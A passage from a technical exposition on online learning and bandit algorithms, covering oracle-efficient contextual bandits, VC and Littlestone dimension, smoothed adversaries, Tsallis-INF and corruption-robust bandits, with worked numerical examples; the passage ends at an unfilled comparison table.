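The omitted factors are large at realistic horizons. In the example, Banihashem and Hajiaghayi's logarithmic factor is about 17, which raises their bound from 11,800 to about 200,000. If all the constants were 1, their bound would fall below the 2023 bound only after about 70 billion rounds. With the settings in their theorem, Buzaglo and Hazan's algorithm picks actions uniformly at random in every round unless the horizon is longer than about 180 million rounds.

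Banihashem and Hajiaghayi's new algorithm is also far too slow to run as described. They prove that its number of oracle calls is polynomial in T, K and ln N, but the degree is very high. With the parameters in the proof, the upper bound on calls per round grows roughly like $T^{30}$, so it exceeds $10^{60}$ even for 100 rounds. By comparison, the algorithm of Syrgkanis and colleagues needs K + 1 calls per round, and Buzaglo and Hazan's needs at most K. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi's theorem shows that near-optimal regret is possible in polynomial time under these assumptions, but leaves open whether a practical algorithm can achieve it.

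### When an oracle isn't enough

Without independent contexts, an optimization oracle helps much less. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) study a learner with N experts, full information and an oblivious adversary. The learner can look up any expert's loss on a given move of the adversary, and has an oracle that instantly finds the best expert for any mixture of moves. Even so, any algorithm that guarantees an average regret below 1/2 needs a total running time of at least order √N, up to logarithmic factors.

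The same paper also gives an algorithm that nearly matches this limit. It reaches an average regret of ε in total time of order $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, again up to logarithmic factors, whereas Hedge takes order $N/\varepsilon^2$. For 10¹² experts and ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of steps from about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁰. But the algorithm needs more rounds than Hedge, because its regret grows like $N^{1/4}\sqrt T$ while Hedge's grows like $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

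For the class of neural networks, √N is $2^{16\times10^9}$, which is as impractical as N. In ordinary statistical learning, a learner with the same kind of oracle needs only on the order of ln N examples to find a good policy. Hazan and Koren call this an exponential gap between what optimization can do in the two settings.

The gap is much smaller when contexts are independent, because past visitors resemble future ones. If two policies have agreed on nearly all visitors so far, they will probably agree on the next one, so it matters little which of them the oracle returns. An unrestricted adversary can choose a next round in which policies with identical records perform differently, and the learner can't predict this from the oracle's answers about past rounds.

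## What changes when the adversary also picks the contexts?

Exp4's regret bound contains ln N, where N is the number of policies, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite class. For many infinite classes, a learner can still keep regret growing more slowly than T if the contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but for some of these classes regret grows in proportion to T if an adversary picks the contexts.

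### A binary search against the learner

Suppose a website scores each visitor's interest in politics from 0 to 1. It has two headlines, one about politics and one about sport, and each visitor would click on exactly one of them, so a visitor's response to either headline reveals the losses for both. A threshold policy shows the politics headline to visitors who score at least θ and the sport headline to everyone else. The policy class contains one such policy for each θ between 0 and 1.

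The adversary tracks the interval of thresholds that fit all the responses so far. It gives the next visitor a score in the middle of that interval and tosses a fair coin to decide which headline the visitor would click on.

| Round | Thresholds that fit so far | Next visitor's score | Visitor clicks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | politics |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | sport |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | sport |
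| 4 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.4375 | politics |

No learner can predict the coin, so every learner loses 1/2 per round on average. The interval halves in each round but never becomes empty, so some threshold fits every response with zero loss (for example, 0.4 after the four rounds in the table). The expected regret is therefore T/2, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, even though the learner sees every loss.

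The adversary can cause regret without reacting to the learner or changing how visitors respond. It could draw a threshold at random before play, let every visitor respond according to that threshold, and send the visitors in the order of a binary search for it. The responses would still look like coin tosses to the learner, because they are the binary digits of a random number. The losses in this version follow a fixed, noiseless rule that is in the policy class, so the contexts alone cause the regret.

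Now suppose the scores are independent draws from the uniform distribution, while an adversary still decides the clicks. The learner can run Hedge on 10,001 evenly spaced thresholds, with a regret bound of about 215 for 10,000 rounds. If the best threshold lies between two of these, it differs from them only on visitors whose scores fall in the same gap. Each gap has one such visitor on average, and almost certainly no gap has ten. The total regret is therefore at most about 225, and in general it grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

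### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two measures of the size of a policy class explain this difference. Both apply to infinite classes, and their standard versions are defined for two actions.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of contexts on which the class can produce every combination of actions. Thresholds can produce both actions on any single score strictly between 0 and 1. On two scores, such as 0.3 and 0.6, they can produce only three of the four combinations:

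| Threshold | Visitor with score 0.3 | Visitor with score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | politics | politics |
| 0.5 | sport | politics |
| 0.8 | sport | sport |

No threshold shows politics to the first visitor and sport to the second, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. Linear classifiers add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Their VC dimension is one more than the number of features.

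With independent contexts, a class of VC dimension $d$ has regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$. This remains true up to logarithmic factors when an adversary picks the losses, which is called the hybrid setting. Until recently, algorithms with this regret had to work through the whole class, while those that used an optimization oracle had regret of order $T^{3/4}$. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) removed this trade-off for adversaries that pick their responses from a known class of functions. Buzaglo and Hazan then removed it for unrestricted responses, with one oracle call per round.

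The Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, replaces the set of contexts with a tree. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, define it as the maximum depth of a tree in which some policy fits every path. At each branching point the adversary presents a context, and the response determines which context comes next. Here are the four paths of a tree of depth 2 for thresholds:

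| First score | Visitor clicks on | Second score | Visitor clicks on | Threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | politics | 0.25 | politics | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | politics | 0.25 | sport | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | sport | 0.75 | politics | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | sport | 0.75 | sport | 0.8 |

The VC dimension requires the second score to be the same in every row, whereas the Littlestone dimension allows it to depend on the first response, which makes all four combinations possible. The binary search can go on forever, so thresholds have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

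Some infinite classes do have a finite Littlestone dimension. For example, the class of all policies that show politics to at most k particular visitors and sport to everyone else has dimension k, however many visitors there are. But Blanchard and Kpotufe call classes with finite dimension "somewhat contrived", because even the class of thresholds has infinite dimension.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, proved that the optimal regret for a class of Littlestone dimension d is of order √(dT). Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had shown in 2009 that it lies between √(dT) and √(dT log T). The lower bound combines the tree with coin tosses:

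1. The adversary divides the game into d phases of T/d rounds and presents a single context throughout each phase.
2. In every round it decides the response by a fair coin, so the learner loses T/2 on average.
3. At the end of a phase, it follows the branch for the more common response. This response beats an even split by about $0.4\sqrt{T/d}$ on average.
4. Some policy fits the whole path, so it matches the more common response in all d phases. Its advantage over the learner adds up to about $0.4\sqrt{dT}$.

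For d = 10 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 126.

Alon and colleagues obtained the upper bound by studying when a random sample represents a stream of data that reacts to the sampling. They mention navigation apps, which measure traffic and also redirect it. Suppose an adversary learns after each item whether that item entered a 1% sample. The adversary can place every new item above all the sampled ones and below all the others. All the sampled items then lie below some threshold, although only 1% of the stream does. Alon and colleagues proved that samples stay representative for every set in a family if and only if the family has finite Littlestone dimension. With independent data, finite VC dimension is enough.

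Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension only if scores are infinitely precise. A tree of depth d has $2^d$ paths, each of which needs its own policy, so a class of N policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ N. 64-bit floating-point numbers can represent about $2^{62}$ values between 0 and 1, so the binary search ends after about 62 rounds if scores are stored in this format. Hedge's regret bound for all these thresholds is about 4,600 over a million rounds. Limited precision protects a model with many parameters much less. For the neural networks with a billion 32-bit parameters in the previous section, log₂ N is 32 billion, so this bound only limits the search to 32 billion rounds.

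### Adversaries that can't aim precisely

The binary search requires the adversary to place contexts in smaller and smaller intervals. In smoothed online learning, which *Online Learning* (2011) introduced, the adversary picks a distribution for the next context, and the context is a random draw from it. The distribution must not be too concentrated. If $\mu$ is a fixed base distribution and $\mu_t$ is the adversary's choice in round t, then every set of contexts A must satisfy

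$$\mu_t(A)\;\le\;\frac{\mu(A)}{\sigma}.$$

The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1. If σ = 1, the adversary must use the base distribution in every round, so the contexts are independent draws. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. Within this restriction, the adversary can choose $\mu_t$ after seeing all earlier rounds. The idea of restricting the adversary this way comes from the analysis of algorithms such as the simplex method, which is fast in practice but extremely slow on some contrived inputs.

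Suppose the base distribution is uniform and σ = 0.01, so that the adversary must spread each draw over at least 1% of the possible scores. Once the interval of fitting thresholds has shrunk to 0.001, the next score misses it at least nine times out of ten. If each hit halves the interval, the adversary gets only about 20 hits in 10,000 rounds. It would hit in every round if it could choose each score exactly.

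Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning against any such adversary. For a class of VC dimension d, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{Td\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}}+d\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The learner extends the method of evenly spaced thresholds. It prepares a finite list of policies such that every policy in the class agrees with one on the list, except on a region of tiny base probability. Then it runs Hedge on the list. The logarithm of the list's length is roughly proportional to d, which is how the VC dimension enters the bound.

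The difficult part is to show that an adaptive adversary can't steer many contexts into one of these regions. The proof compares its contexts with a larger pool of independent draws:

1. In each round, imagine k independent draws from the base distribution. Accept each draw with a probability equal to σ times the ratio of the adversary's density to the base density at that point. The smoothness condition ensures that this is never above 1.
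2. Each draw has an overall chance σ of acceptance, and an accepted draw has exactly the adversary's distribution. It can therefore serve as the context for the round.
3. The chance that all k draws fail is $(1-\sigma)^k$. For σ = 0.01 and k = 1,375, this is about one in a million.
4. Over 10,000 rounds, all the adversary's contexts therefore belong to a pool of about 14 million independent draws with a probability of 99%. A region that contains few members of the pool can contain only few of the adversary's contexts.

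### Learning without the base distribution

The prepared list depends on the base distribution, which a website seldom knows. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gave the first algorithm that works without this knowledge when the responses are arbitrary. The algorithm, R-Cover, builds its lists from past contexts, and its regret is of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors.

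σ matters much more when the base distribution is unknown. The table compares the orders of regret for a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and the extra logarithmic factors.

| σ | Base distribution known | Base distribution unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12,700 | 31,600 |
| 0.0001 | 14,400 | 316,000 |

This is probably because a base distribution can cover many separate regions of contexts, and an adversary can stay in one region for a while before moving to another. A learner that knows the base distribution has policies ready for all the regions, while one that doesn't has to start again in each. Blanchard proves that this extra regret is unavoidable. For some class of VC dimension d, every learner's regret is at least the smaller of $\tfrac1{12}\sqrt{dT(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$ and T/24, even when the responses follow a fixed policy without noise. This lower bound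 is about 2,600 in the example with σ = 0.01.

R-Cover isn't a practical algorithm for large classes. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives one that needs only a single oracle call per round. Like Buzaglo and Hazan's algorithm, it puts Gaussian noise on the contexts seen so far, but it runs without being given the base distribution, σ or the horizon. The noise works because, when policies have agreed on nearly all earlier contexts, a smoothed adversary can rarely find new contexts on which they disagree. The regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is larger than R-Cover's by a factor of √d, or about 3.2 in the example.

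Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, study a learner that predicts a number and incurs the squared error as its loss. For this problem, R-Cover had a guarantee only for pseudo-regret. Their algorithm, Hedge-Cover, has expected regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors, where d is a version of the VC dimension for numerical predictions. This result settles how small the regret can be, but the algorithm is unusable in practice because it runs Hedge on $(2T+1)^T$ experts, or about 17 trillion for ten rounds.

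How much more freedom could the adversary have before learning becomes impossible? Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, give an almost complete answer. Suppose the adversary has to pick its distributions from some family. Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against it if and only if there is a base distribution $\mu_0$ and a function ρ such that

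$$\mu(A)\;\le\;\rho\big(\mu_0(A)\big)$$

for every set A and every distribution $\mu$ in the family, where ρ(z) goes to 0 as z does. The original condition is the special case ρ(z) = z/σ. If the general condition fails, there are infinitely many separate regions to which the adversary can give some fixed probability ε. It can then arrange these regions in an order and run a binary search over them, which forces regret of order εT.

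Regret can grow linearly in T even when the adversary picks only a small share of the contexts. Suppose a competitor sends bots that make up a random 1% of a site's visitors and chooses their scores by binary search. The other 99% have independent scores and click at random, so no policy can predict their responses. The learner's regret is then at least 0.005T. This bound is below √T after 10,000 rounds (50 versus 100) but above it after a million (5,000 versus 1,000).

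Thresholds also determine whether linear classifiers are learnable against a restricted adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that such an adversary, whether oblivious or adaptive, can make linear classifiers unlearnable only if it can make thresholds along a single direction unlearnable.

Another remedy is to weaken the comparator instead of the adversary. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) does this with relaxed benchmarks. For example, if we counted a threshold as wrong on every visitor whose score is within 0.01 of it, the binary search would cause errors for the comparator as well as the learner.

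### Four combinations of losses and contexts

The table shows how worst-case regret grows with T, leaving out logarithmic factors. Losses are stochastic if their distribution depends only on the action and the context. In the last column, the learner has bandit feedback and each action's mean loss is a linear function of the context. When the losses are adversarial, this function can change every round.

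| Losses | Contexts | N policies | Thresholds | Linear losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Independent | √T | √T | √T |
| Stochastic | Adversarial | √T | T | √T |
| Adversarial | Independent | √T | √T | √T |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | √T | T | T |

The bounds in the column for N policies come from Exp4. The entries in the threshold column depend entirely on how the contexts are chosen, as the binary search showed. Against a smoothed adversary, the two entries of T in that column would become √T. With linear losses, an adversary must control both the losses and the contexts to force regret of order T.

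The second row separates thresholds from linear losses, even though linear losses can make a threshold policy optimal. Suppose that, for a visitor with score x, politics has a mean loss of $\tfrac12-\tfrac12(x-\theta)$ and sport has a mean loss of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(x-\theta)$. The best policy shows politics when x is at least θ. But the wrong headline adds only |x − θ| to the mean loss, which is small for visitors near the threshold. A binary search for θ sends visitors ever closer to it, so the added losses are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their total stays below 1 however long the search lasts. In the original example, the wrong headline added a full unit of loss even for visitors very close to the threshold.

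### When the mean losses follow a fixed function

Linear UCB extends the optimism of UCB to contexts. The learner fits a linear function to each action's observed losses, computes a margin of error for the current context, and takes the action with the lowest plausible loss. Suppose the features are a visitor's interest in news and in sport. If the site has shown a headline only to people who follow the news, its margin for sports fans is wide. Once it has tried the headline on both groups, it can predict the response of anyone with a mix of the two interests.

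The number of features limits the number of unfamiliar directions, so an adversary can surprise the learner with unfamiliar contexts only to a limited extent. *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2026) traces the study of this problem with adversarial contexts to two 2011 papers, one by Wei Chu and colleagues and the other by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

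SquareCB, from Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, works with other kinds of function too. It assumes realizability, meaning that the true mean losses follow some function in a known class. An adaptive adversary may choose the contexts. The learner uses an online regression oracle, a subroutine that predicts losses and updates itself after each observation. Each round runs like this:

1. The oracle predicts the loss of every action in the current context.
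2. The learner identifies the action $b$ with the lowest prediction.
3. It gives every other action $a$ the probability $1/(K+\gamma g_a)$, where $g_a$ is the difference between the predictions for $a$ and $b$. The remaining probability goes to $b$.
4. It draws an action, observes the loss and passes it to the oracle.

If the predicted losses for politics, sport and science are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and γ = 100, the probabilities of choosing them are about 90%, 8% and 2%. An action that looks only slightly worse than the best one is tried more often than one that looks much worse.

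The proof shows that the expected regret in a round is at most of order K/γ plus γ times the oracle's expected squared error on the action taken. In other words, the learner can do badly only when the oracle also makes an error from which it can learn. Let Q be the oracle's regret in squared error over the whole game, compared with the best function in the class. With a suitable γ, the learner's regret is at most

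$$4\sqrt{KTQ}+8\sqrt{KT\ln(2/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For linear functions with d coefficients, Q is of order d ln(T/d), so the regret is of order √T up to a logarithmic factor. For ten actions, 20 coefficients and a million rounds, d ln(T/d) is about 216. If Q equals this value, the first term is about 186,000, or 0.19 per round, which is a weak guarantee for so simple a model.

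SquareCB relies on its oracle to handle adversarial contexts. If the class consists of threshold functions that jump from 0 to 1, the adversary can choose contexts by binary search to keep the oracle making errors, and Q grows in proportion to T. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) raises a related practical objection. The oracle needs a guarantee for data that an adaptive adversary generates, and the paper identifies efficient algorithms with such guarantees only for specific classes of functions. A neural network trained by gradient descent can serve as the oracle, but there is then no proven value of Q to put into SquareCB's bound.

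A fixed gap between the best action and the others doesn't generally restore logarithmic regret either. Foster and Rakhlin prove that for some finite classes with a constant gap, no algorithm achieves regret logarithmic in both T and the number of functions. General versions of UCB and Thompson sampling have regret logarithmic in T, but it can grow in proportion to the number of functions.

Adversarial contexts also raise the regret bound only slightly in some problems where the learner takes a series of actions in each episode. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) let an adversary decide which actions are available, as when a robot arm temporarily loses the use of a joint. The rewards and the effects of each action stay fixed. With L possible contexts, the bound rises by a factor of only about √(ln L).

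### Adversarial losses with independent contexts

Neu and Olkhovskaya (2020), in *Efficient and robust algorithms for adversarial linear contextual bandits*, reverse the assumptions. In each round, the adversary chooses a vector $\theta_{t,a}$ of d coefficients for each action $a$ without seeing the round's context $x_t$, which is drawn independently from a known distribution. The loss of action $a$ is the inner product $\langle x_t,\theta_{t,a}\rangle$.

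Competing with an arbitrary comparator policy would normally be hopeless, but the learner can do it here because the best policy has a simple form. For a context x, the expected total loss of always taking action $a$ is the inner product of x with the sum of that action's expected vectors. The best policy takes the action with the lowest expected total loss, so it is a linear classifier.

The algorithm, LinExp3, estimates each action's total loss vector and uses exponential weights in the current context. It has to estimate d coefficients from one observed loss. The simpler of its two versions divides the loss by the action's probability, as Exp3 does, and multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1}x_t$, where Σ is the average of $xx^{\mathsf T}$ over the context distribution. The matrix corrects for features that vary together or have large values. The estimate is right on average only if the contexts come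 from that distribution, so the proof fails when an adversary picks them.

A more refined version has regret of order √(KdT), up to logarithmic factors. For ten actions, 20 features and a million rounds, this is about 14,100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The simpler version also works when losses are only approximately linear. If they differ from a linear function by at most ε, its regret is of order $(Kd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, the last term adds about 0.045 per round, and playing more rounds doesn't reduce it.

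*First- and Second-Order Bounds for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits* (Olkhovskaya, Mayo and colleagues, 2023) obtains lower regret when a good policy exists. If the best policy's total loss is L*, the regret is of order $K\sqrt{dL^*}$, up to logarithmic factors. In the same example, a policy that loses 1% of the time has L* = 10,000, which gives a regret of about 4,500. The result requires the context distribution to have a log-concave density, as a normal distribution does.

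### When the adversary picks both

If the adversary controls both losses and contexts, a learner can't compete with the class of all policies. The adversary can present a new context in every round and decide which of two actions is right by a coin toss, so the learner loses T/2 on average over T rounds. Because no context repeats, some fixed policy chooses the right action in every round and loses nothing.

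Restricting the comparator to linear classifiers doesn't help, even if the losses are linear in the context. Thresholds are linear classifiers of a single score, and the adversary can run the binary search with loss functions that are constant in the score but change from round to round.

Exp4 avoids this problem with a finite class, but its running time is proportional to N, and an optimization oracle can't fully remove this dependence without further assumptions about the contexts. A designer therefore has to choose a smaller class, assume the contexts are smoothed, or give the learner extra help, such as a mentor it can query about unfamiliar contexts.

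Dai and colleagues must choose a comparison class for a search system that sends each query to one of M embedding models, which turn queries and items into vectors to match them. An adversary may pick the queries, but the expected reward for each query-item pair stays fixed. Competing with the best single model would ignore that different models suit different queries, and competing with every possible routing rule is intractable. They choose rules that score each model by a quadratic function of the query. Their algorithm's regret is of order $s\sqrt{MT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the largest number of dimensions that any of the models uses internally. However, this bound is for a linearized version of regret, because the original objective isn't convex.

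## Can one algorithm have both guarantees?

UCB1 can fail completely against an adversary, while Exp3's guarantee stays at order √T even on random losses. A website rarely knows which kind of losses it will face. In *The best of both worlds*, Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) asked whether one algorithm could have logarithmic regret when the losses are random and regret of order √(KT) when they are adversarial, without knowing which kind it faces. Their algorithm came within logarithmic factors of this, and a later one, Tsallis-INF, achieves both rates for pseudo-regret.

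### Start optimistic and test for trouble

Bubeck and Slivkins's algorithm, SAO, begins by assuming that the losses are random. With two headlines, a simplified version has three phases:

1. **Exploration.** The site shows each headline with probability 1/2 until their estimated average losses differ by more than $24c/\sqrt t$, where $c$ is of order ln T.
2. **Exploitation.** Suppose that this takes τ rounds and that politics looks better. In each later round t, the site shows sport with probability τ/(2t) and politics otherwise.
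3. **Adversarial phase.** If the data stop looking random, the site switches to Exp3.P for the rest of the game.

After every exploitation round, the site runs two kinds of test. The first checks whether politics still leads by roughly the same margin as at the end of exploration. The second compares two estimates of each headline's average loss: the plain average over the rounds in which the site showed it, and the importance-weighted average. If a headline does well early, when the site shows it often, but badly later, the plain average gives the good rounds too much weight and the two estimates diverge.

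Sport must appear rarely enough to keep regret low, but often enough for the tests to work. If exploration lasts 10,000 rounds, the share of rounds in which the site shows sport falls to 5% by round 100,000 and to 0.5% by round 1,000,000. Bubeck and Slivkins proved that this is enough. For K actions, the full algorithm's regret is of order $(K/\Delta)\ln^2T\,\ln K$ on random losses, where Δ is the smallest gap, and $\sqrt{KT}\,\ln^{3/2}T\,\ln K$ against an adversary.

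They called their solution a "theoretical proof of concept", and its constants are too large for practical use. In a game of a million rounds with a gap of 0.1, the exploration phase would need about 11 million rounds to end if $c$ were exactly ln T.

Auer and Chiang (2016) refined the tests in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, reducing the pseudo-regret on random losses to order log T. Their algorithm still needs the horizon T as an input, and it can't return to its first mode if a test wrongly indicates that the losses aren't random.

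### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, did without tests altogether. Their algorithm works like Exp3, with the same importance-weighted estimates, but it turns estimated total losses into probabilities by a different rule. In round t it picks the probabilities $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_a p(a)\hat L_{t-1}(a)-2\sqrt t\,\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)}.$$

The first sum favours actions with low estimated losses. The second rewards spreading the probability over many actions. The solution is

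$$p_t(a)=\frac{t}{\big(\hat L_{t-1}(a)-z_t\big)^2},$$

where $z_t$ is a number below all the estimated totals, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A computer can find it in a few steps of Newton's method. The rule doesn't involve the horizon.

Suppose that after about 10,000 rounds the estimated total losses are 4,000 for politics and 5,000 for sport. Tsallis-INF then shows sport with a probability of about 0.8%. Exp3, with the best learning rate for 10,000 rounds, would show it with a probability of about 0.02%, because its weights fall exponentially as the loss grows, much faster than the power of the loss that Tsallis-INF uses.

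The higher figure is close to what random losses require. To keep pseudo-regret at order (ln T)/Δ, a learner should take a worse action with probability about $1/(\Delta^2t)$ in round t, here 1%. Taking it more often adds too much regret, and taking it less often makes the learner too likely to be wrong about which action is best.

In a blog post, *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck recalls that he and Jean-Yves Audibert introduced the rule in 2009 as a case of PolyINF, only to remove the factor $\sqrt{\ln K}$ from Exp3's bound. It was a surprise that the rule also adapts to random losses, since nothing in it refers to a probability distribution of losses.

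### How one bound gives two rates

The proof starts from a single bound that holds for all losses. In simplified form, it is

$$\bar R_T\;\le\;c\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\ne a^*}\sqrt{\frac{p_t(a)}{t}},$$

where $a^*$ is the best action, $c$ is a constant and $p_t(a)$ is averaged over the learner's runs. The square roots of K probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt K$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt t$ is at most $2\sqrt T$. The pseudo-regret is therefore at most $2c\sqrt{KT}$, whoever picks the losses.

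If the losses are random, the pseudo-regret also has an exact formula, $\bar R_T=\sum_t\sum_a\Delta(a)p_t(a)$. The proof plays the bound off against this formula. Since $\sqrt{xy}\le(x+y)/2$ for any non-negative numbers,

$$c\sqrt{\frac{p_t(a)}{t}}\;\le\;\frac12\,\Delta(a)p_t(a)+\frac{c^2}{2\Delta(a)\,t}.$$

Summing over rounds and actions turns the first term on the right into half the pseudo-regret, which we can subtract from both sides. What remains is

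$$\bar R_T\;\le\;c^2\,(1+\ln T)\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{1}{\Delta(a)}.$$

This is called a self-bounding argument. Choosing sport with probability p adds Δp to the pseudo-regret, but the bound allows only $c\sqrt{p/t}$. If p stayed well above $c^2/(\Delta^2t)$, the pseudo-regret would exceed the bound, so p has to fall.

The argument requires a bound that shrinks as the learner settles on the best action. The Exp3 proof doesn't give one, because its variance term can be as large as K in every round, whatever the probabilities are.

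Zimmert and Seldin's full worst-case bound for Tsallis-INF is $4\sqrt{KT}+1$. For the two headlines with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 5,660, compared with about 1,670 for Exp3 with a known horizon. The bound for random losses is about 750, compared with 829 for UCB1. Tsallis-INF matches the rates of both algorithms, but its worst-case constant is higher than Exp3's when there are few actions. A second version lowers the worst-case bound to about 3,120 by measuring losses from 1/2 instead of 0 before dividing by the probability.

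The proof assumed that only one action is best. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret* (Zhang, 2026) credits Shinji Ito with removing this assumption in 2021.

The logarithmic bound also covers a case between random and adversarial losses, in which the mean losses change over time but the gaps between them stay the same. All headlines might get fewer clicks at night, for example. The formula for pseudo-regret still holds, so the proof does too. In simulations of such environments, Zimmert and Seldin found that UCB1 and Thompson sampling could have almost linear regret. On ordinary random losses with means near 1/2, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1 and Exp3.

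### A limit on what one algorithm can do

Auer and Chiang proved that these successes can't extend to every kind of regret. An algorithm with logarithmic pseudo-regret on random losses can't also have expected regret of order √T against adaptive adversaries. More generally, if an algorithm's pseudo-regret on random losses grows more slowly than $(\ln T)^\beta$ for some $\beta < 2$, then for every $\alpha < 1$ there is an adaptive adversary that forces expected regret of at least order $T^\alpha$ when T is large enough.

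The proof exploits how rarely such a learner explores:

1. **Begin with random losses.** Politics has a loss of 1/2 in every round, and sport has a mean loss of 5/8.
2. **Find a phase with little exploration.** Divide the game into phases, each three times as long as the one before. There are order ln T phases. If the learner shows sport only order ln T times in total, there is a phase in which it shows sport just a few times on average.
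3. **Make sport better from that phase on.** Its mean loss drops to 3/8. The learner has so few observations of sport in this phase that it misses the change with a probability that falls more slowly than any power of 1/T.
4. **React to the learner.** If the learner misses the change, the adversary keeps sport good, and the learner falls far behind it. If the learner starts to show sport more often, the adversary makes sport bad again.

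Tsallis-INF can have pseudo-regret of order √T even against this adversary because pseudo-regret compares the learner with the same headline in every run, while expected regret compares it with the best headline in each run. Suppose that the learner misses the change in one run out of 100 and finishes that run 10,000 behind sport. In the other 99 runs, politics is the best headline and the learner does about as well as politics. The expected regret is then 10,000/100 = 100. The pseudo-regret against politics is close to zero, because the learner shows politics nearly all the time even in the bad run. Against sport it is negative, because sport does much worse than the learner in the other 99 runs.

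An oblivious adversary can't switch back, so a learner that notices the change may show each headline during its good period and do better than if it had always shown either one. These runs have negative regret, which offsets the bad runs in the average but doesn't reduce the regret in the bad runs themselves. Auer and Chiang's theorem therefore also rules out √T guarantees that hold with high probability, even against an oblivious adversary.

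The limit does not apply to SAO, because its pseudo-regret on random losses is of order ln² T. SAO can therefore explore more, and its adversarial guarantee holds for expected regret and with high probability. A designer who wants a guarantee against adversarial losses in individual runs, and not only on average, must accept roughly one more factor of ln T in the regret on random losses.

### When an adversary alters some of the losses

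A site's losses may be random except for a small share that bots have distorted. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) models this situation. In each round, random losses are drawn for all the actions. An adversary who sees these losses and the learner's probabilities, but not its choice, may then change the losses. The total corruption C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any action's loss in that round. If the losses are 0 or 1, C is the number of rounds the adversary altered.

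Standard algorithms are fragile here because they base most decisions on a short trial. An adversary that alters about log T early losses can make the best headline look bad, and a learner that permanently drops that headline will have regret proportional to T.

Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of an elimination algorithm in parallel. In each round, the learner picks a copy at random, choosing copy ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. If the total corruption C is 1,000, the tenth copy is exposed to only about one unit of it on average, because that copy is used in about one round out of 1,024. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it rules out an action, all the faster copies drop that action too. The learner doesn't need to know C. Ignoring further logarithmic factors, the regret is of order $\sum_a(KC+\ln T)/\Delta(a)$.

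*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm, BARBAR, for which corruption adds a separate term to the regret bound. BARBAR works in epochs of growing length and never eliminates an action. In each epoch, it estimates the gaps using only data from the previous epoch and takes each action about $1/\hat\Delta^2$ times. Any corruption has a limited effect because the algorithm soon discards the affected data. The regret is of order $KC+\sum_a(\ln T)/\Delta(a)$, up to logarithmic factors.

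An adversary can make this algorithm actually incur the factor K by making all the actions look equally good for one epoch. The next epoch then becomes about K times as long, and the learner spends it taking every action equally often. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) prevents this attack by modifying BARBAR so that the observed rewards no longer affect the length of an epoch.

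Tsallis-INF handles corruption without modification. Altering the losses changes the formula for pseudo-regret by at most 2C, so $\bar R_T\ge\sum_t\sum_a\Delta(a)p_t(a)-2C$. Let $S=\sum_a(\ln T)/\Delta(a)$. Multiplying this lower bound by a fraction λ before using it in the self-bounding argument gives a regret bound of order $S/\lambda+\lambda C$. When C is large, the best λ makes this of order $\sqrt{SC}$, so the overall bound is of order $S+\sqrt{SC}$.

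The table compares these rates for ten headlines, nine of which have a gap of 0.1, over a million rounds. It leaves out constants and extra logarithmic factors.

| Corruption C | Layered elimination | BARBAR | Tsallis-INF, altered losses | Tsallis-INF, original losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
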